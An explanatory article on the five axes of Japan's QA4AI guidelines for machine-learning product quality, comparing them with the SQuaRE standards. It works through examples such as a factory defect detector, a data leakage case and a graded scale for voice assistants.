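# The five axes of Japan's QA4AI guidelines for AI product quality

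## Why machine learning was given its own quality assurance guidelines

Quality assurance means confirming that a product performs as required and showing this to the people who depend on it. This definition comes from *東芝が考えるAI品質保証について* (島田, 2022), slides that Toshiba's chief executive presented to Japan's Digital Agency. Ordinary software has an established process for this, in which engineers write down what the program must do, refine that description until every detail is clear, and then test from the details back up to the whole. This process is poorly suited to software that learns from examples, and in May 2019 a Japanese consortium published separate guidance for such software, the AI Product Quality Assurance Guidelines.

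### The consortium and its guidelines

The Consortium of Quality Assurance for Artificial-Intelligence-based Products and Services, or QA4AI Consortium, publishes the guidelines. In *編集にあたって*, their introduction to a journal issue on AI quality, 中島, 中谷 and 滝澤 (2022) describe it as a voluntary body centred on industry that also involves government and universities. Hideto Ogawa of Hitachi listed himself as vice-chair of its steering committee in *ポジショントーク* (2023), and Takahiro Toku of Mitsubishi Electric listed a steering role in *QA for the Better* (2025). Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) use "QA4AI" as a general abbreviation for quality assurance of AI systems, unrelated to the consortium.

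The first edition came out a year before the other main Japanese document on the subject, the Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline of the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, which AIST (2025) dates to June 2020. *Guidelines for Quality Assurance of Machine Learning-based Artificial Intelligence* (Ishikawa, Masuda and colleagues, 2020) presented the consortium's work at an international software engineering conference in July 2020. Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency cited the next edition, from August 2020, in a document on AI in plant safety. The book review *機械学習工学* (石井, 2023) lists the July 2022 edition as the newest at the time of writing and puts the interval between updates at roughly a year. In September 2025, SmartHR's *LLMを搭載したプロダクトの品質保証の模索と学び* (2025), a talk on testing products built on language models, referred its audience to the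 April 2025 edition.

The guidelines assess a product along five axes. *Introduction of QA4AI guideline(VUI)* (Matsu, 2022), a set of slides by a co-author that appeared a month after the July 2022 edition, briefly describes each. Data Integrity concerns whether the developers have enough suitable data and have kept training data separate from the data for checking. Model Robustness covers the trained model's accuracy, its stability when the input varies, and any loss of quality after an update. System Quality is the quality of the whole product, not just the model. Process Agility concerns how quickly the development team can respond to what it learns. Customer Expectation concerns whether the team has a good relationship with its client. Each axis has a checklist, and the consortium recommends keeping the five in balance.

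### Two ways of building software

The argument for separate guidelines starts from a contrast between deductive and inductive programming. 込山 and 向山 (2022), two engineers at NEC, draw this contrast in *SQuaRE 品質モデルの AI へのマッピング*, which compares the July 2022 edition of the guidelines with the international standards for software quality.

A tax calculator is an example of deductive development. The law sets the rates and thresholds, an analyst turns the law into a specification, and a programmer turns the specification into code, keeping the logic equivalent at each step. A tester can pick an income, work out the correct tax by hand and compare it with the program's answer. If the two differ, somebody has made a mistake, and the tester can usually find the line where it was made.

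For a system that spots defective metal parts on a production line, nobody can write down, in terms of pixels, what a scratch looks like from every angle and in every light. So the developers collect several thousand photographs, label each one "good" or "defective", and run a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. This is inductive development, in which the program is derived from examples. To test the model, the developers show it new photographs and count how often it is right. The result is a percentage, whereas the tax calculator's tester could mark each case correct or incorrect.

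### The case for separate treatment

A reviewer can trace any output of the tax calculator to a line of code, and that line to a clause of the law. The defect detector's output can't be traced this way, because its behaviour comes from the photographs. If every scratched part in the collection lay on a dark tray, the model may have learned to recognise dark trays, and no design document would reveal it. People still choose the photographs, decide the labels and pick the model's structure, and a good deal of ordinary code surrounds the model, from the camera driver to the controls for the arm that removes rejected parts. In *機械学習品質マネジメントの体系化に向けて*, an article from the AIST team, 小西, 大岩 and 妹尾 (2022) accordingly describe testing against a specification as impossible only in certain places in the software.

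込山 and 向山 accept that the training data can be seen as the specification, but they point out that the conditions of use then stay implicit. A tax specification states which tax year it covers, whereas somebody has to work out which lighting, alloys and cameras a set of three thousand photographs covers.

Even a good team will lack a complete specification for machine learning software. As 小西 and colleagues explain, developers use machine learning to produce software too complex for anyone to specify, with data in place of the specification, so the usual basis for testing is missing. Specifications for conventional software are rarely complete either, and a partial specification still supports useful tests. 中島 and colleagues recall that in the mid-2010s the debate centred on the "test oracle" problem, the lack of a reliable way to tell what the right output is for a given input, and that metamorphic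 testing helped. In metamorphic testing, the tester checks a relation between outputs instead of a single output. For instance, a scratch detector should give the same result after a photograph is brightened slightly. A tester can check thousands of such relations without defining a scratch, but this only partly makes up for the missing specification, because a model can satisfy all of them and still be wrong about scratches.

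Quality criteria are harder to define for language models. A working paper for fiscal 2025 by AI品質マネジメントイニシアティブ, an AI quality management group hosted by AIST, contrasts these models with demand forecasting and image classification, where developers could at least define the criterion as an accuracy figure. The criteria for free text are mostly vague, and lists of them, including the one in the QA4AI guidelines, contain qualities such as ethical soundness that are extremely hard to quantify.

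Some error is also unavoidable. 島田 gives the example of a handwritten digit that could be a 4 or a 9. People cannot settle which it is, and no amount of training will make a model reliably right about it. Conventional programs contain errors too, but a bug in the tax calculator is a departure from the specification, and a programmer who finds it can remove it. The detector's error rate is a property of the component, and the client has to decide how much error to accept. The rate may be tiny on a clean, narrow task, and the designers of the wider system can send doubtful parts to a human inspector, so a product can be acceptable even if its model is imperfect.

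Updating a model is also difficult because training fits its parameters to the whole data set together. Suppose the developers add five hundred photographs of a new type of dent and retrain. The model may get better at detecting dents but begin to miss scratches that it used to catch, although nobody changed anything related to scratches. Engineers call this "changing anything changes everything". Conventional software also suffers regressions, but a programmer can usually work out which parts depend on the line that changed. 込山 and 向山 treat preventing such losses when developers revise a trained model as specific to AI, although it resembles what software engineers call maintainability. The premise is that these losses can happen after an update, not that they happen with any particular frequency. A team that reruns a fixed collection of old cases after each retraining will catch many of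 them, provided the collection contains the right cases.

Leaving the model unchanged does not solve the problem, because the conditions it works in change. If a new supplier delivers shinier metal or a lamp over the line ages, accuracy can fall even though the software is the same. Conventional software has a similar problem, since a tax calculator goes wrong when parliament changes the rates. But the calculator is correct until the new rates take effect, and parliament's announcement tells the programmer what to alter. The factory gets no such notice about the metal, so unless it keeps checking a sample of the detector's results by hand, it may learn of the drop in accuracy from its customers.

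From these premises 込山 and 向山 conclude that, with machine learning, it is hard to predict what quality a developer can guarantee and to agree on it beforehand. A developer and a client can still agree on a target score, the test set for measuring it, and what happens if the model falls short, but they cannot agree with any confidence on how the detector will do with next year's parts. JDLA (2021), a handbook from the Japan Deep Learning Association on quality in AI development contracts, has a section on the difficulty of negotiating quality and another on ways to secure it other than fixing it when the parties sign. In the plant-safety document from FDMA, an AI vendor reports having "a hard time" getting plant owners to understand how reliable its product is.

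This argument depends mostly on the missing specification. Ordinary software also has errors, regressions and decay, but engineers manage them by checking the specification to see what went wrong, what a change affects and when the program is out of date. Without a specification, each of these problems is harder to manage.

小西 and colleagues make a commercial argument for shared guidelines, rather than leaving each company to develop its own. Without an accepted quality assurance method, a company cannot reassure its customers. After an accident, it cannot show that its precautions were reasonable, so it may face excessive product liability. It also cannot profit from doing better than its rivals, because buyers cannot see the difference. Companies and their customers lack a common understanding, which no company can create alone.

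### Could the existing standards be extended instead?

None of this shows that the industry needed a separate document. Software engineering already had an international quality standard, which Japan had done much to develop, and the obvious alternative was to add to it.

That standard is SQuaRE (Systems and software Quality Requirements and Evaluation), the ISO/IEC 25000 series. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) describes it as a tree with four quality models at the top: product quality, data quality, quality in use and IT service quality. Each model branches into characteristics, and most of these branch into sub-characteristics. For example, product quality includes reliability, which includes fault tolerance. Quality measures at the ends of the branches define how to quantify each item, and the tree can be extended with new branches.

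Kuwajima and Ishikawa (2019), in *Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposed additions to SQuaRE. They cited an earlier questionnaire survey by Ishikawa and Yoshioka on the difficulties engineers perceive in building machine-learning systems. They kept SQuaRE as the base and asked how it should change, given the nature of machine learning and the European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. The ethics guidelines divide seven key requirements into sub-requirements and then into questions for the developer, such as whether the team has considered how an attacker might exploit the system. 仲道, 大橋 and colleagues, in *要求に応じた機械学習ソフトウェアの品質特性と測定方式の導出方法の提案と評価*, also extended the SQuaRE characteristics to machine-learning software. They defined measurements for the characteristics and offered a way to derive from a project's requirements which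 ones matter most. In a trial on two characteristics, functional correctness and maturity, they compared the results with what developers considered important and judged the method effective.

The standards bodies also produced a quality model for AI systems, ISO/IEC 25059, which was published in 2023 in the SQuaRE series. Before the project began, 込山, the convenor of the SQuaRE working group, agreed with the project's leader that the new standard would follow the existing standard's rule that anyone who customises the quality model must mark each change and give the reason for it. 込山 and 向山 list the changes in the 2022 draft, and the same items appear in the contents pages of the published standard (ISO, 2023).

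| Item | Where it sits in SQuaRE | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Functional adaptability (new) | Functional suitability | Learning from new data and earlier results so as to cope with a changing environment |
| Functional correctness (modified) | Functional suitability | Allowance for the fact that probabilistic methods err at some rate |
| User controllability (new) | Usability | A person or an outside agent can step in when the system behaves unexpectedly |
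| Transparency (new) | Usability; satisfaction | Stakeholders have the information to judge whether the system suits their purpose |
| Robustness (new) | Reliability | A set level of correctness despite unexpected input, biased input or outside interference |
| Intervenability (new) | Security | People can intervene in the system's functions to prevent harm |
| Societal and ethical risk mitigation (new) | Freedom from risk | Accountability, fairness, compliance with the law |

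The iTeh Standards catalogue entry *ISO/IEC TS 25058:2024* (2024) describes further SQuaRE guidance on evaluating AI systems. *Software engineering*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, records a revision of ISO/IEC 25059 that began in August 2024.

The objection has considerable force, because engineers can extend the standard and have done so. But in extending SQuaRE, they agreed with the people writing the guidelines that machine learning is different. arc42, a site on software quality, quotes the standard's reason for modifying functional correctness, which is that AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances". Adding functional adaptability would likewise make little sense if environments didn't change. The two groups also overlapped. Fuyuki Ishikawa, who co-wrote the 2019 proposal to adapt SQuaRE, was first author of the consortium's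 conference paper a year later.

The consortium can justify a separate document by timing and scope. Companies were already selling machine-learning products in 2019, four years before ISO/IEC 25059 was published. On scope, 込山 and 向山 find that System Quality is close to SQuaRE's quality in use, while Model Robustness and Data Integrity resemble its product and data models but cover narrower matters specific to machine learning. Of the 30 checklist items under these three axes, they match 14 to something in SQuaRE as it stood before ISO/IEC 25059 and class the other 16 as specific to AI. Even the 14 matches are generous, because SQuaRE defines its qualities for use under stated conditions, and the two engineers relaxed that requirement to make the comparison. Customer Expectation and Process Agility have no counterpart among the SQuaRE quality models. SQuaRE treats stakeholders' needs as an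 input to the requirements and the development process as an influence on quality, so it evaluates neither as a quality in itself. Yet these two axes follow most directly from the conclusion that nobody can fully predict quality in advance. If the parties cannot fix quality at the start, the client has to understand what it is buying, and the team has to keep improving the product after release.

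This reply is weaker than it appears. The count of 16 would be lower today, since ISO/IEC 25059 now covers robustness and legal compliance, which were both unmatched. SQuaRE is also only one part of conventional quality management. 込山 and 向山 themselves suggest in a footnote that Process Agility might map onto the ISO/IEC 33000 series, which covers the assessment of development processes. A determined engineer could probably assemble most of the five axes from existing standards and their extensions. The guidelines save engineers that work and add worked examples for particular kinds of product. According to 石井, the July 2022 edition covered self-driving vehicles, industrial plants, voice interfaces, content generation and the automatic reading of text. These are sound practical reasons for a separate document, but they do not show that ordinary standards cannot cover machine learning.

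The consortium still expects developers to do ordinary testing. Matsu, presenting the chapter on voice interfaces, tells them to look beyond the machine-learning parts and plan unit tests of single components, integration tests of components working together, and system tests of the complete product. If a smart speaker understands every word but sends the wrong command to the air conditioner, it has an ordinary software bug that ordinary tests can find.

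## Data Integrity and Model Robustness, the axes for data and models

Data Integrity covers the data that developers use to train and test a model, and Model Robustness covers the resulting model. 込山 and 向山 list 11 checklist items for Data Integrity and 10 for Model Robustness in the July 2022 edition of the guidelines.

These lists have probably changed. *Towards Guidelines for Assessing Qualities of Machine Learning Systems* (2020) gives 49 items across the five axes, while 込山 and 向山 list 46, though the difference may only reflect how each counted. A team starting a project now should take the exact wording from the April 2025 edition and use the 2022 lists as a guide to the topics.

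### Data Integrity

The Data Integrity items range from how much data the team has to whether it may lawfully use that data. 込山 and 向山 matched each item to a characteristic in SQuaRE where they could, and classed the rest as specific to AI.

| Data Integrity item | Match in SQuaRE |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency of training data | None |
| Validity of training data | Accuracy, completeness, consistency, credibility, currentness, precision, traceability |
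| Fit of training data to requirements | None |
| Appropriateness of training data (bias and fairness) | None |
| Complexity of training data | None |
| Nature of training data | None |
| Value ranges of training data | None |
| Legality of training data | Compliance, confidentiality |
| Validity of test data | None |
| Effects of online learning | Traceability |
| Soundness of data-processing programs | Recoverability |

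Sufficiency depends on coverage as well as volume. Suppose the team building the defect detector has three thousand photographs, but only four show a scratch on brushed aluminium under the night shift's lighting. The model will be weak on that combination despite the large total. Good evidence of sufficiency would be a table of the combinations of conditions the product will meet, with the number of photographs for each and a minimum the team set beforehand. 込山 and 向山 describe a similar approach in AIQM, the AIST guideline, where developers work out the combinations of situations and supply enough data for correct inference in each. The relevant conditions depend on the product. For voice interfaces, Matsu notes that the sound the recogniser receives for the same words varies with the speaker's sex, the device's location and the speaker's distance from it.

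The range of values in the training data also matters. If every training photograph has a brightness between 90 and 160 on a 255-point scale and the night shift's photographs have a brightness of 60, the team has no evidence of how the model will handle the night shift's photographs. Comparing the training ranges with production logs would reveal the gap.

込山 and 向山 explain complexity as how complex the data are for the inference the model has to make, including the danger of oversimplifying them. If the developers shrink each photograph until a hairline scratch disappears, no model can find the scratch. They can check for this by showing the shrunken photographs to an experienced inspector. The "nature" of the data is the vaguest item. It plausibly means their statistical properties, such as outliers, missing values and measurements that always rise and fall together. If so, a short written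 profile of the data would be suitable evidence.

Validity concerns whether the data are right. For the detector, the main risk is wrong labels, so two inspectors could label the same sample independently and the team could report how often they disagree. If they disagree on 8% of the photographs, the team would need to explain why a model agrees with the labels 97% of the time. Automated rules help with simpler defects. One interviewee in *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) described dashboards that apply rules for completeness, validity, reasonableness and consistency, and said that they improved the model's performance and gave the organisation's leaders confidence, though this is only one person's account. Such a dashboard can confirm that every photograph has a label, but not that the label is correct.

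Fit to requirements and appropriateness involve bias and fairness, which 込山 and 向山 consider important because a model's behaviour depends heavily on its training data. A team can compare the make-up of its data with the people or objects the product will serve, and report error rates separately for each group. 込山 and 向山 suggest that these items might belong under a "quality in use" for data, meaning that evaluators would inspect the data set and also judge how a model trained on it affects users and society. SQuaRE's data model did not include this concept when they wrote.

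The evidence for legality is a record, for each batch of data, of its source, the licence or consent that covers it, and the purposes these allow. 込山 and 向山 find the guidelines more binding on legality than SQuaRE, which does not mention the law in its data characteristics. The guidelines treat privacy unevenly. 石井 says that AIQM covers privacy and security and the guidelines do not, but Matsu reports that the chapter on voice interfaces covers the handling of voice data and that a lawyer reviewed it.

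If a product keeps learning after release (online learning), its developers have to monitor, control and verify the data they add, replace or delete. Otherwise a factory worker who habitually overrides the detector could retrain it by accident. A log of data changes and a test that each new version must pass before it goes live would be evidence of control. The programs that crop, label and divide the data are ordinary software, so unit tests suit them. Testing them is important because a bug that swaps the labels in one folder will damage the model without producing an error message.

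The remaining item, validity of test data, includes whether the test data are independent of the training data. All the scores under Model Robustness depend on it.

Teams can also compare this list with a newer official one, the data quality checklist that Japan's AI Safety Institute published in May 2026 to accompany its *Data Quality Management Guidebook* (2026). The guidebook covers how to maintain data quality continually and is not limited to the data behind a single product.

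### Model Robustness

The Model Robustness axis is broader than its name, and only one of its ten items concerns robustness in the strict sense. *Quality Assurance for AI-based Systems* (2021) distinguishes an AI component's robustness, meaning its resilience to perturbations, from how well it fits the data. The axis covers both, as well as the quality of the testing and what happens to the model over time.

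| Model Robustness item | Match in SQuaRE |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Functional correctness |
| Generalisation | Functional completeness |
| Sufficiency of evaluation | Maturity |
| Soundness of model structure | None |
| Validity of verification | Maturity |
| Robustness | None |
| Diversity of test data | Maturity |
| Verification after updates | Maturity |
| Staleness | None |
| Soundness of the model as a program | None |

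A team can support the accuracy item with a score and the threshold it agreed with the client, but it has to choose the right score. If only 1% of parts are defective, a detector that passes every part is 99% accurate, but its recall, the share of defective parts it catches, is zero. A detector that rejects every part has 100% recall, so the team also needs to report how many good parts the detector rejects. Sufficient evaluation requires a set of measures that together reveal both kinds of failure.

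Products without a simple right answer need a graded scale. Matsu gives a five-level example for voice interfaces. At level 1, the user asks for music and gets a fortune-telling service. At level 3, the device plays music by the wrong singer, and at level 5 it does what the user meant. Matsu regards levels 1 to 3 as involving quality that users take for granted, although tolerance for such failures varies by product. The evidence of quality would be the share of test requests at each level, since an average score could hide how they are distributed.

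Generalisation is how well the model performs on data it was not trained on. It is usually assessed by comparing the model's scores on training data and test data. If the detector catches 99% of defects in the training photographs but only 80% in new ones, it has partly memorised the training photographs. 込山 and 向山 also note that correct outputs for the training inputs do not ensure correct outputs for inputs that arrive later, in operation.

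The developers could show that they compared the model's structure with a simpler alternative and can justify the extra complexity. Soundness as a program means that the model runs properly as software. Developers often compress a model to fit cheaper hardware, so they should confirm that the compressed version in the factory gives the same answers as the version they tested and runs within the available time and memory.

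For an auditor to check a robustness claim, it must specify the model or system, the behaviour it must maintain, the conditions and the acceptable result, according to *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026). For the detector, the claim might be that recall stays above 85% when the photographs contain random noise of a stated strength. Passing that test is not evidence that the detector can handle blur or fog, because evidence about one type of change does not apply to others. This is why diversity of test data is on the same list. A team that tests only noise can report an excellent robustness score and still have a detector that fails when the lens gets dirty. The team should also report any loss of accuracy or efficiency, since Owotogbe and colleagues note that improving robustness can reduce either. 込山 and 向山 report that AIQM requires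 developers to record the techniques they used to improve a model's stability and the results.

The items on updates and staleness apply after the model's first test. For updates, the team should compare the old and new versions separately for each type of defect. An overall gain from 90% to 92% can include a drop from 95% to 85% on scratches. For staleness, the evidence is a regular sample of production results checked by hand and a written threshold at which the team must act. The speed of retraining comes under Process Agility.

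### When the test data are not independent

Data leakage occurs when test information reaches the training data, or when the two sets share material that they should not. In a hypothetical case, a team tests a defect detector on 200 defective parts, but 120 of the test photographs are near-copies of training photographs, perhaps because the camera took several shots of each part and the developers divided the shots randomly between the two sets. The team then repeats the test with dimmed photographs to measure robustness.

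| Defective parts | Number | Caught in normal light | Caught when dimmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copies of training photographs | 120 | 119 (99.2%) | 118 (98.3%) |
| New parts | 80 | 64 (80%) | 52 (65%) |
| Whole test set | 200 | 183 (91.5%) | 170 (85%) |

The headline recall is 91.5%, but the factory will only ever see new parts, and on those the recall is 80%. Out of every 1,000 defective parts, the client expects about 85 to slip through and will actually get about 200. The headline figure is a weighted average of the two groups:

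0.6 × 99.2% + 0.4 × 80% = 91.5%

The score therefore depends on the share of near-copies in the test set as well as on the model. With 180 near-copies instead of 120, the same model would score about 97%.

The robustness result is also wrong. Dimming appears to lower the score by 6.5 percentage points, but on new parts it lowers it by 15. A dimmed near-copy still closely resembles a photograph that the model has memorised, so the score on near-copies barely falls, which makes the average drop smaller. Adding blur or noise to the same test set would not solve this, because the new robustness scores would have the same fault.

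Removing the near-copies leaves only 80 parts, so the estimate is rough. The 95% Wilson confidence interval for recall on new parts runs from about 70% to 87%. The team needs more new parts before it can promise the client 80%, but it can already say that 91.5% is too high.

To prevent this kind of leakage, the developers should divide the data by part, so that all photographs of one part are in the same set. Dividing by production date is stricter and closer to real use. They can also search for near-identical images across the two sets and collect a new batch of parts for testing after training has finished. Even a clean test set becomes less reliable if they keep adjusting the model to improve its results on that set.

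Responsibility for catching the leak falls under validity of test data in Data Integrity and validity of verification in Model Robustness. If a program divided the data incorrectly, it also falls under the soundness of data-processing programs. A data engineer might correctly confirm that the test photographs have the right labels, and a model engineer that recall exceeds the threshold, without either noticing the leak. Somebody has to compare the two data sets, and the person who signs off the model's scores should ask to see that comparison.

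A similar case appears in 竹下 (2026), *AI品質のために「工程」に着目するべし*, a short talk from 16 July 2026 by a member of Corpy, a Japanese firm that checks AI systems for clients. In-house testing had given a recall above 90%, but Corpy found data leakage, concluded that the figure was false and advised a redesign of the training data. The slide omits what the system did, how the leak arose and what the recall was afterwards, so readers can't tell how large the error was. The case is believable because this kind of mistake is easy to make, but Corpy has an interest in the story. 竹下 was also selling the firm's third-party checks, which are organised around the five axes, and the firm's head helped write the guidelines. The case does not show how common leakage is, or that a team would have missed it without the guidelines.

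An outside auditor can find such a leak only with the right access. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish black-box access, which only lets an auditor query the model and see its outputs, from white-box access to the model's internals and "outside-the-box" access to material such as data, code and documents. An auditor with black-box access could notice that the detector does worse on new parts, but would need the data to establish that the original test set overlapped with the training set.

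### How well the SQuaRE matches fit

込山 and 向山 find a SQuaRE match for four of the 11 data items and six of the ten model items. A company that already works with SQuaRE can use the mapping to see where its existing procedures might apply, but some of the matches are loose.

They match generalisation to functional completeness, which they describe as how far the software covers the necessary tasks and purposes. But a detector can cover every task and still do badly on new photographs. The two engineers match four items about testing to maturity, which they interpret as how long a system runs normally after thorough testing has removed its defects. Maturity is a result of good testing, but measuring it would not necessarily show whether the test data were diverse. They match data-processing programs to recoverability, which covers what happens when something fails, but a program that divides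 the data wrongly can run for years without failing.

A few of the gaps are also debatable. The two engineers match AIQM's "reliability of the program" to SQuaRE's reliability, performance efficiency and security, yet they consider the guidelines' item on the model's soundness as a program specific to AI. The items may differ in detail, but much of what a team would check under either, such as speed and memory use, is ordinary software quality. The engineers had a good reason to reject a match between complexity and SQuaRE's understandability, which is about whether people can understand the data, whereas the guidelines' item is about what the model can infer from them.

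The most consequential gap is that none of the data characteristics 込山 and 向山 cite matches validity of test data. The 120 near-copies could satisfy those characteristics by being accurate, complete, consistent and up to date, because the problem is their similarity to data in another set. A company that relied on those characteristics alone could approve the leaking test set.

ISO/IEC 25059 has since filled the gap for robustness. When 込山 and 向山 wrote, the ISO/IEC committee on AI was also preparing ISO/IEC 5259, a five-part series on data quality for machine learning. A company making the comparison today should therefore redo it for the data items too.

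### What practitioners think of such checks

Other researchers and practitioners also want checks like these. Owotogbe and colleagues reviewed 74 studies and derived 43 requirements for auditing the robustness of AI systems. Between 8 July and 15 August 2026, 128 researchers and practitioners rated every requirement on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They agreed in 81.2% of the 5,504 ratings. The study was not about the guidelines, but ten of its requirements concern data and models, and several of these closely resemble items on these two axes.

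| Requirement in the survey | Nearest items in the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Data cover the relevant groups, scenarios and edge cases | Sufficiency, value ranges |
| Checks for noise, errors, leakage, imbalance and other defects | Validity of training data, validity of test data |
| Identification of subgroups and sources of bias in the data | Appropriateness |
| Probing the model with perturbations, attacks and shifted data | Robustness, diversity of test data |
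| Reassessment after changes in data, models or conditions | Verification after updates, staleness |

The researchers called a requirement "strongly supported" if its median rating was at least 4 and at least 75% of respondents agreed with it. Of the 43 requirements, 41 met both conditions. The other two also had medians of at least 4, but between 60% and 75% of respondents agreed with them. So at least 77 of the 128 respondents agreed with each of the ten data and model requirements, and at least eight of those requirements had agreement from 96 or more respondents.

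Respondents also supported some checks that are missing from the two lists. One is to look for causes of failure such as shortcut learning, where a model relies on a misleading clue, as the detector that recognises dark trays does. A generalisation test would reveal this only if the test photographs included scratched parts on light trays. Another check is to specify what the model is intended for and what it is unsuitable for. The survey also lists explainability as a model requirement, whereas the guidelines cover it under System Quality.

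The survey is weaker evidence for the requirements than its percentages suggest. The researchers invited 1,720 people, found largely by searching GitHub and LinkedIn for relevant experience, and 8.31% replied. People who work on robustness and volunteer for a survey about it are likely to favour robustness checks. Respondents also rated each requirement separately, without having to choose between them, so the results give little help to a team that has time for only half the list. Leakage shares a requirement with noise, missing data and several other defects, so nobody rated it on its own. The ratings cover relevance and practicality, and Owotogbe and colleagues have not yet tested whether the requirements work in real audits.

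## System Quality, Process Agility and Customer Expectation, the axes for product, team and client

System Quality covers the whole product, Process Agility the team that builds and maintains it, and Customer Expectation the client. A defect detector with clean data and sound test scores can still be a poor product. It may be too slow for the production line, its developers may need six months to train it to detect a new type of dent, or the client may have bought it believing that it never misses a scratch. 込山 and 向山 list 25 items under these three axes in the July 2022 edition. Ogawa's outline of the June 2023 edition shows the same five axes.

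### System Quality

Although System Quality resembles SQuaRE's quality in use, 込山 and 向山 match only four of its nine items to a SQuaRE characteristic.

| System Quality item | Match in SQuaRE |
|---|---|
| Appropriateness of the value delivered | Effectiveness |
| The AI's effect on the system | None |
| Suitability of the units of evaluation | None |
| Limiting the harm from accidents | Freedom from risk |
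| Avoiding accidents | Freedom from risk |
| Limiting the AI's influence | None |
| Stakeholders' acceptance | Usefulness, trust |
| Legality | None |
| Allowance for decline in quality | None |

A defect detector's value might be that it reduces inspection hours or customer complaints, and recall measures neither. Comparing inspection hours and returned parts before and after installation would give better evidence. 込山 and 向山 match this item to effectiveness, but they note that a broad reading of "value" would cover all of quality in use.

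To judge the AI's effect on the system, a team has to follow a wrong output through the rest of the product. *Towards Guidelines for Assessing Qualities of Machine Learning Systems* describes a case at Fujitsu's accounting centre, where a trained model replaced human operators in sorting purchase order requests. The model sometimes chose the wrong category, and the root cause was hard to find. Fujitsu therefore added a monitoring system and a correction engine based on experts' rules, and retrained the model when monitoring found too many failures. The monitor and correction engine can improve the product without changing the model. They also need to be checked, because a monitor that misses errors makes the product look better than it is.

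The unit of evaluation is the part of the product that a team tests as one piece. Suppose a voice assistant has a speech recogniser that is right 97% of the time, an interpreter that is right 98% of the time, and ordinary code that sends the correct command 99.9% of the time. If the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the result, the whole chain is right about 95% of the time (0.97 × 0.98 × 0.999). About one request in 20 therefore fails, even though each component scores well. Testing the whole chain would reveal these failures but not their source, so the team needs to test both the chain and its components. SQuaRE mentions evaluating components according to the system's architecture, but 込山 and 向山 point out that it does not make this a quality characteristic.

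### Grading a voice assistant

The five-level scale for voice interfaces grades the whole product by what it does for the user. The examples here come from Matsu.

| Level | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The wrong function runs | The user wants to go to a convenience store and the device makes a phone call |
| 2 | The right function does the wrong thing | The user asks it to stop the music and it skips to the next track |
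| 3 | The right action has the wrong content | The user names a destination and it sets a different one |
| 4 | The result is acceptable but not quite right | The user asks for a summer song and gets one that few people associate with summer |
| 5 | The device does what the user meant | The user asks for a summer song and gets a summer favourite |

Suppose a team grades 1,000 requests and finds 800 at level 5, 150 at level 4 and 50 at levels 1 to 3. The team could accurately report a success rate of either 80% or 95%. The assistant does exactly what the user meant 80% of the time, and 95% of the time it avoids the failures at levels 1 to 3, where Matsu places the quality that users take for granted. Someone who makes 20 requests a day would get about four imperfect results, one of them a basic failure.

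The two figures also rise with different improvements. If better music recommendations move 50 requests from level 4 to level 5, the first figure rises to 85% and the second stays at 95%. If the team instead raises 25 of the basic failures to level 4, the first stays at 80% and the second rises to 97.5%. A client who worries about accidental phone calls should ask for the second figure, and one who sells a music service may care more about the first.

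Neither figure measures the accuracy of the speech recogniser. The device can skip to the next track even when the recogniser transcribes "stop the music" perfectly, and it can respond correctly when the recogniser mishears a word that makes no difference to the command. A system can therefore be worse or better than its model's score suggests.

The scale does not measure harm either. Another of Matsu's level 2 examples is a car seat that rises when the user asks it to recline. This could injure someone, but it gets the same grade as skipping a track. The team should therefore read each of the 50 basic failures as well as count them.

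### Accidents, acceptance and decline

The car seat also illustrates the three items on accidents and the AI's influence. The car could require confirmation before moving the seat, which would make an accident less likely. A motor that stops when it meets resistance would limit the harm if one happened. A fixed rule could limit the AI's influence by blocking every seat command while the car is moving, regardless of the model's output. None of these measures requires a better speech recogniser. Matsu reports that the chapter on voice interfaces covers similar dangers: unintended operation, misheard commands to other equipment, and navigation systems that distract a driver with too much information or with information at the wrong moment.

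Stakeholders' acceptance includes assurance and explainability. For the detector, the team could give inspectors its test records and a picture marking the area that led the model to reject a part. JDLA's handbook notes that explainability is hard to measure directly, so a client and a developer would normally agree on a technique instead, such as a decision tree or Grad-CAM, which highlights the influential parts of an image. Inspectors may find such a picture convincing even when the model is wrong, so their acceptance doesn't show that the model is accurate.

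The evidence for legality depends on what the product does and where the client sells it. For decline in quality, the team should show what the product will do when the model gets worse. It might, for instance, send every part to a human inspector until a new version is ready. Staleness, which falls under Model Robustness, concerns the model itself.

### Process Agility

Seven of the 11 Process Agility items concern the speed of data collection, development, problem analysis, recovery, improvement, release and keeping up with new technology. Suppose a new supplier's shinier metal causes the detector to miss scratches. The factory takes five days to notice. The team then needs two days to find the cause, ten to collect and label new photographs, three to retrain and test the model, and two to release it. The whole process takes 22 days. Halving the time for collecting and labelling photographs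 would save five days, compared with a day and a half for retraining and testing. Once the factory notices the problem, it could recover within an hour by going back to human inspection, so a team should record its recovery time separately from the time it takes to improve the model.

The causes of change vary by product. For voice interfaces, Matsu's examples are newly common words and changing user needs. For language models, a contributor to a working paper by AI品質マネジメントイニシアティブ treats evaluation as part of continuous improvement, which includes examining logs from the live product as well as testing during development.

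Two further items, sufficient automation and proper configuration management, make this speed safer. Automation can run the same tests on every new version. Configuration management records which data, code and settings produced each version. Without those records, a team that releases a bad model may be unable to restore the previous one or work out what changed.

The remaining two items are team suitability and stakeholders' acceptance. In the Fujitsu case, interviewees said that developing and running the system took several kinds of expertise, which could make it hard to communicate and coordinate. A suitable team for the detector would therefore include someone who knows metal defects as well as people who can train models. System Quality also has an item called stakeholders' acceptance, but here it plausibly concerns how the team works. For example, a client that must document every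 change to its factory may not want a new model each week, even if the team can supply one.

### Customer Expectation

The five Customer Expectation items are stakeholders' level of expectation, understanding of the technology, expectations of operation, and need to meet standards, and the relationship with them. 石井 translates the axis as "customer satisfaction" and describes it as evaluation by users. The items do not quite fit that reading, because they mostly concern what stakeholders expect and need, and a client can misunderstand a product and still be satisfied with it.

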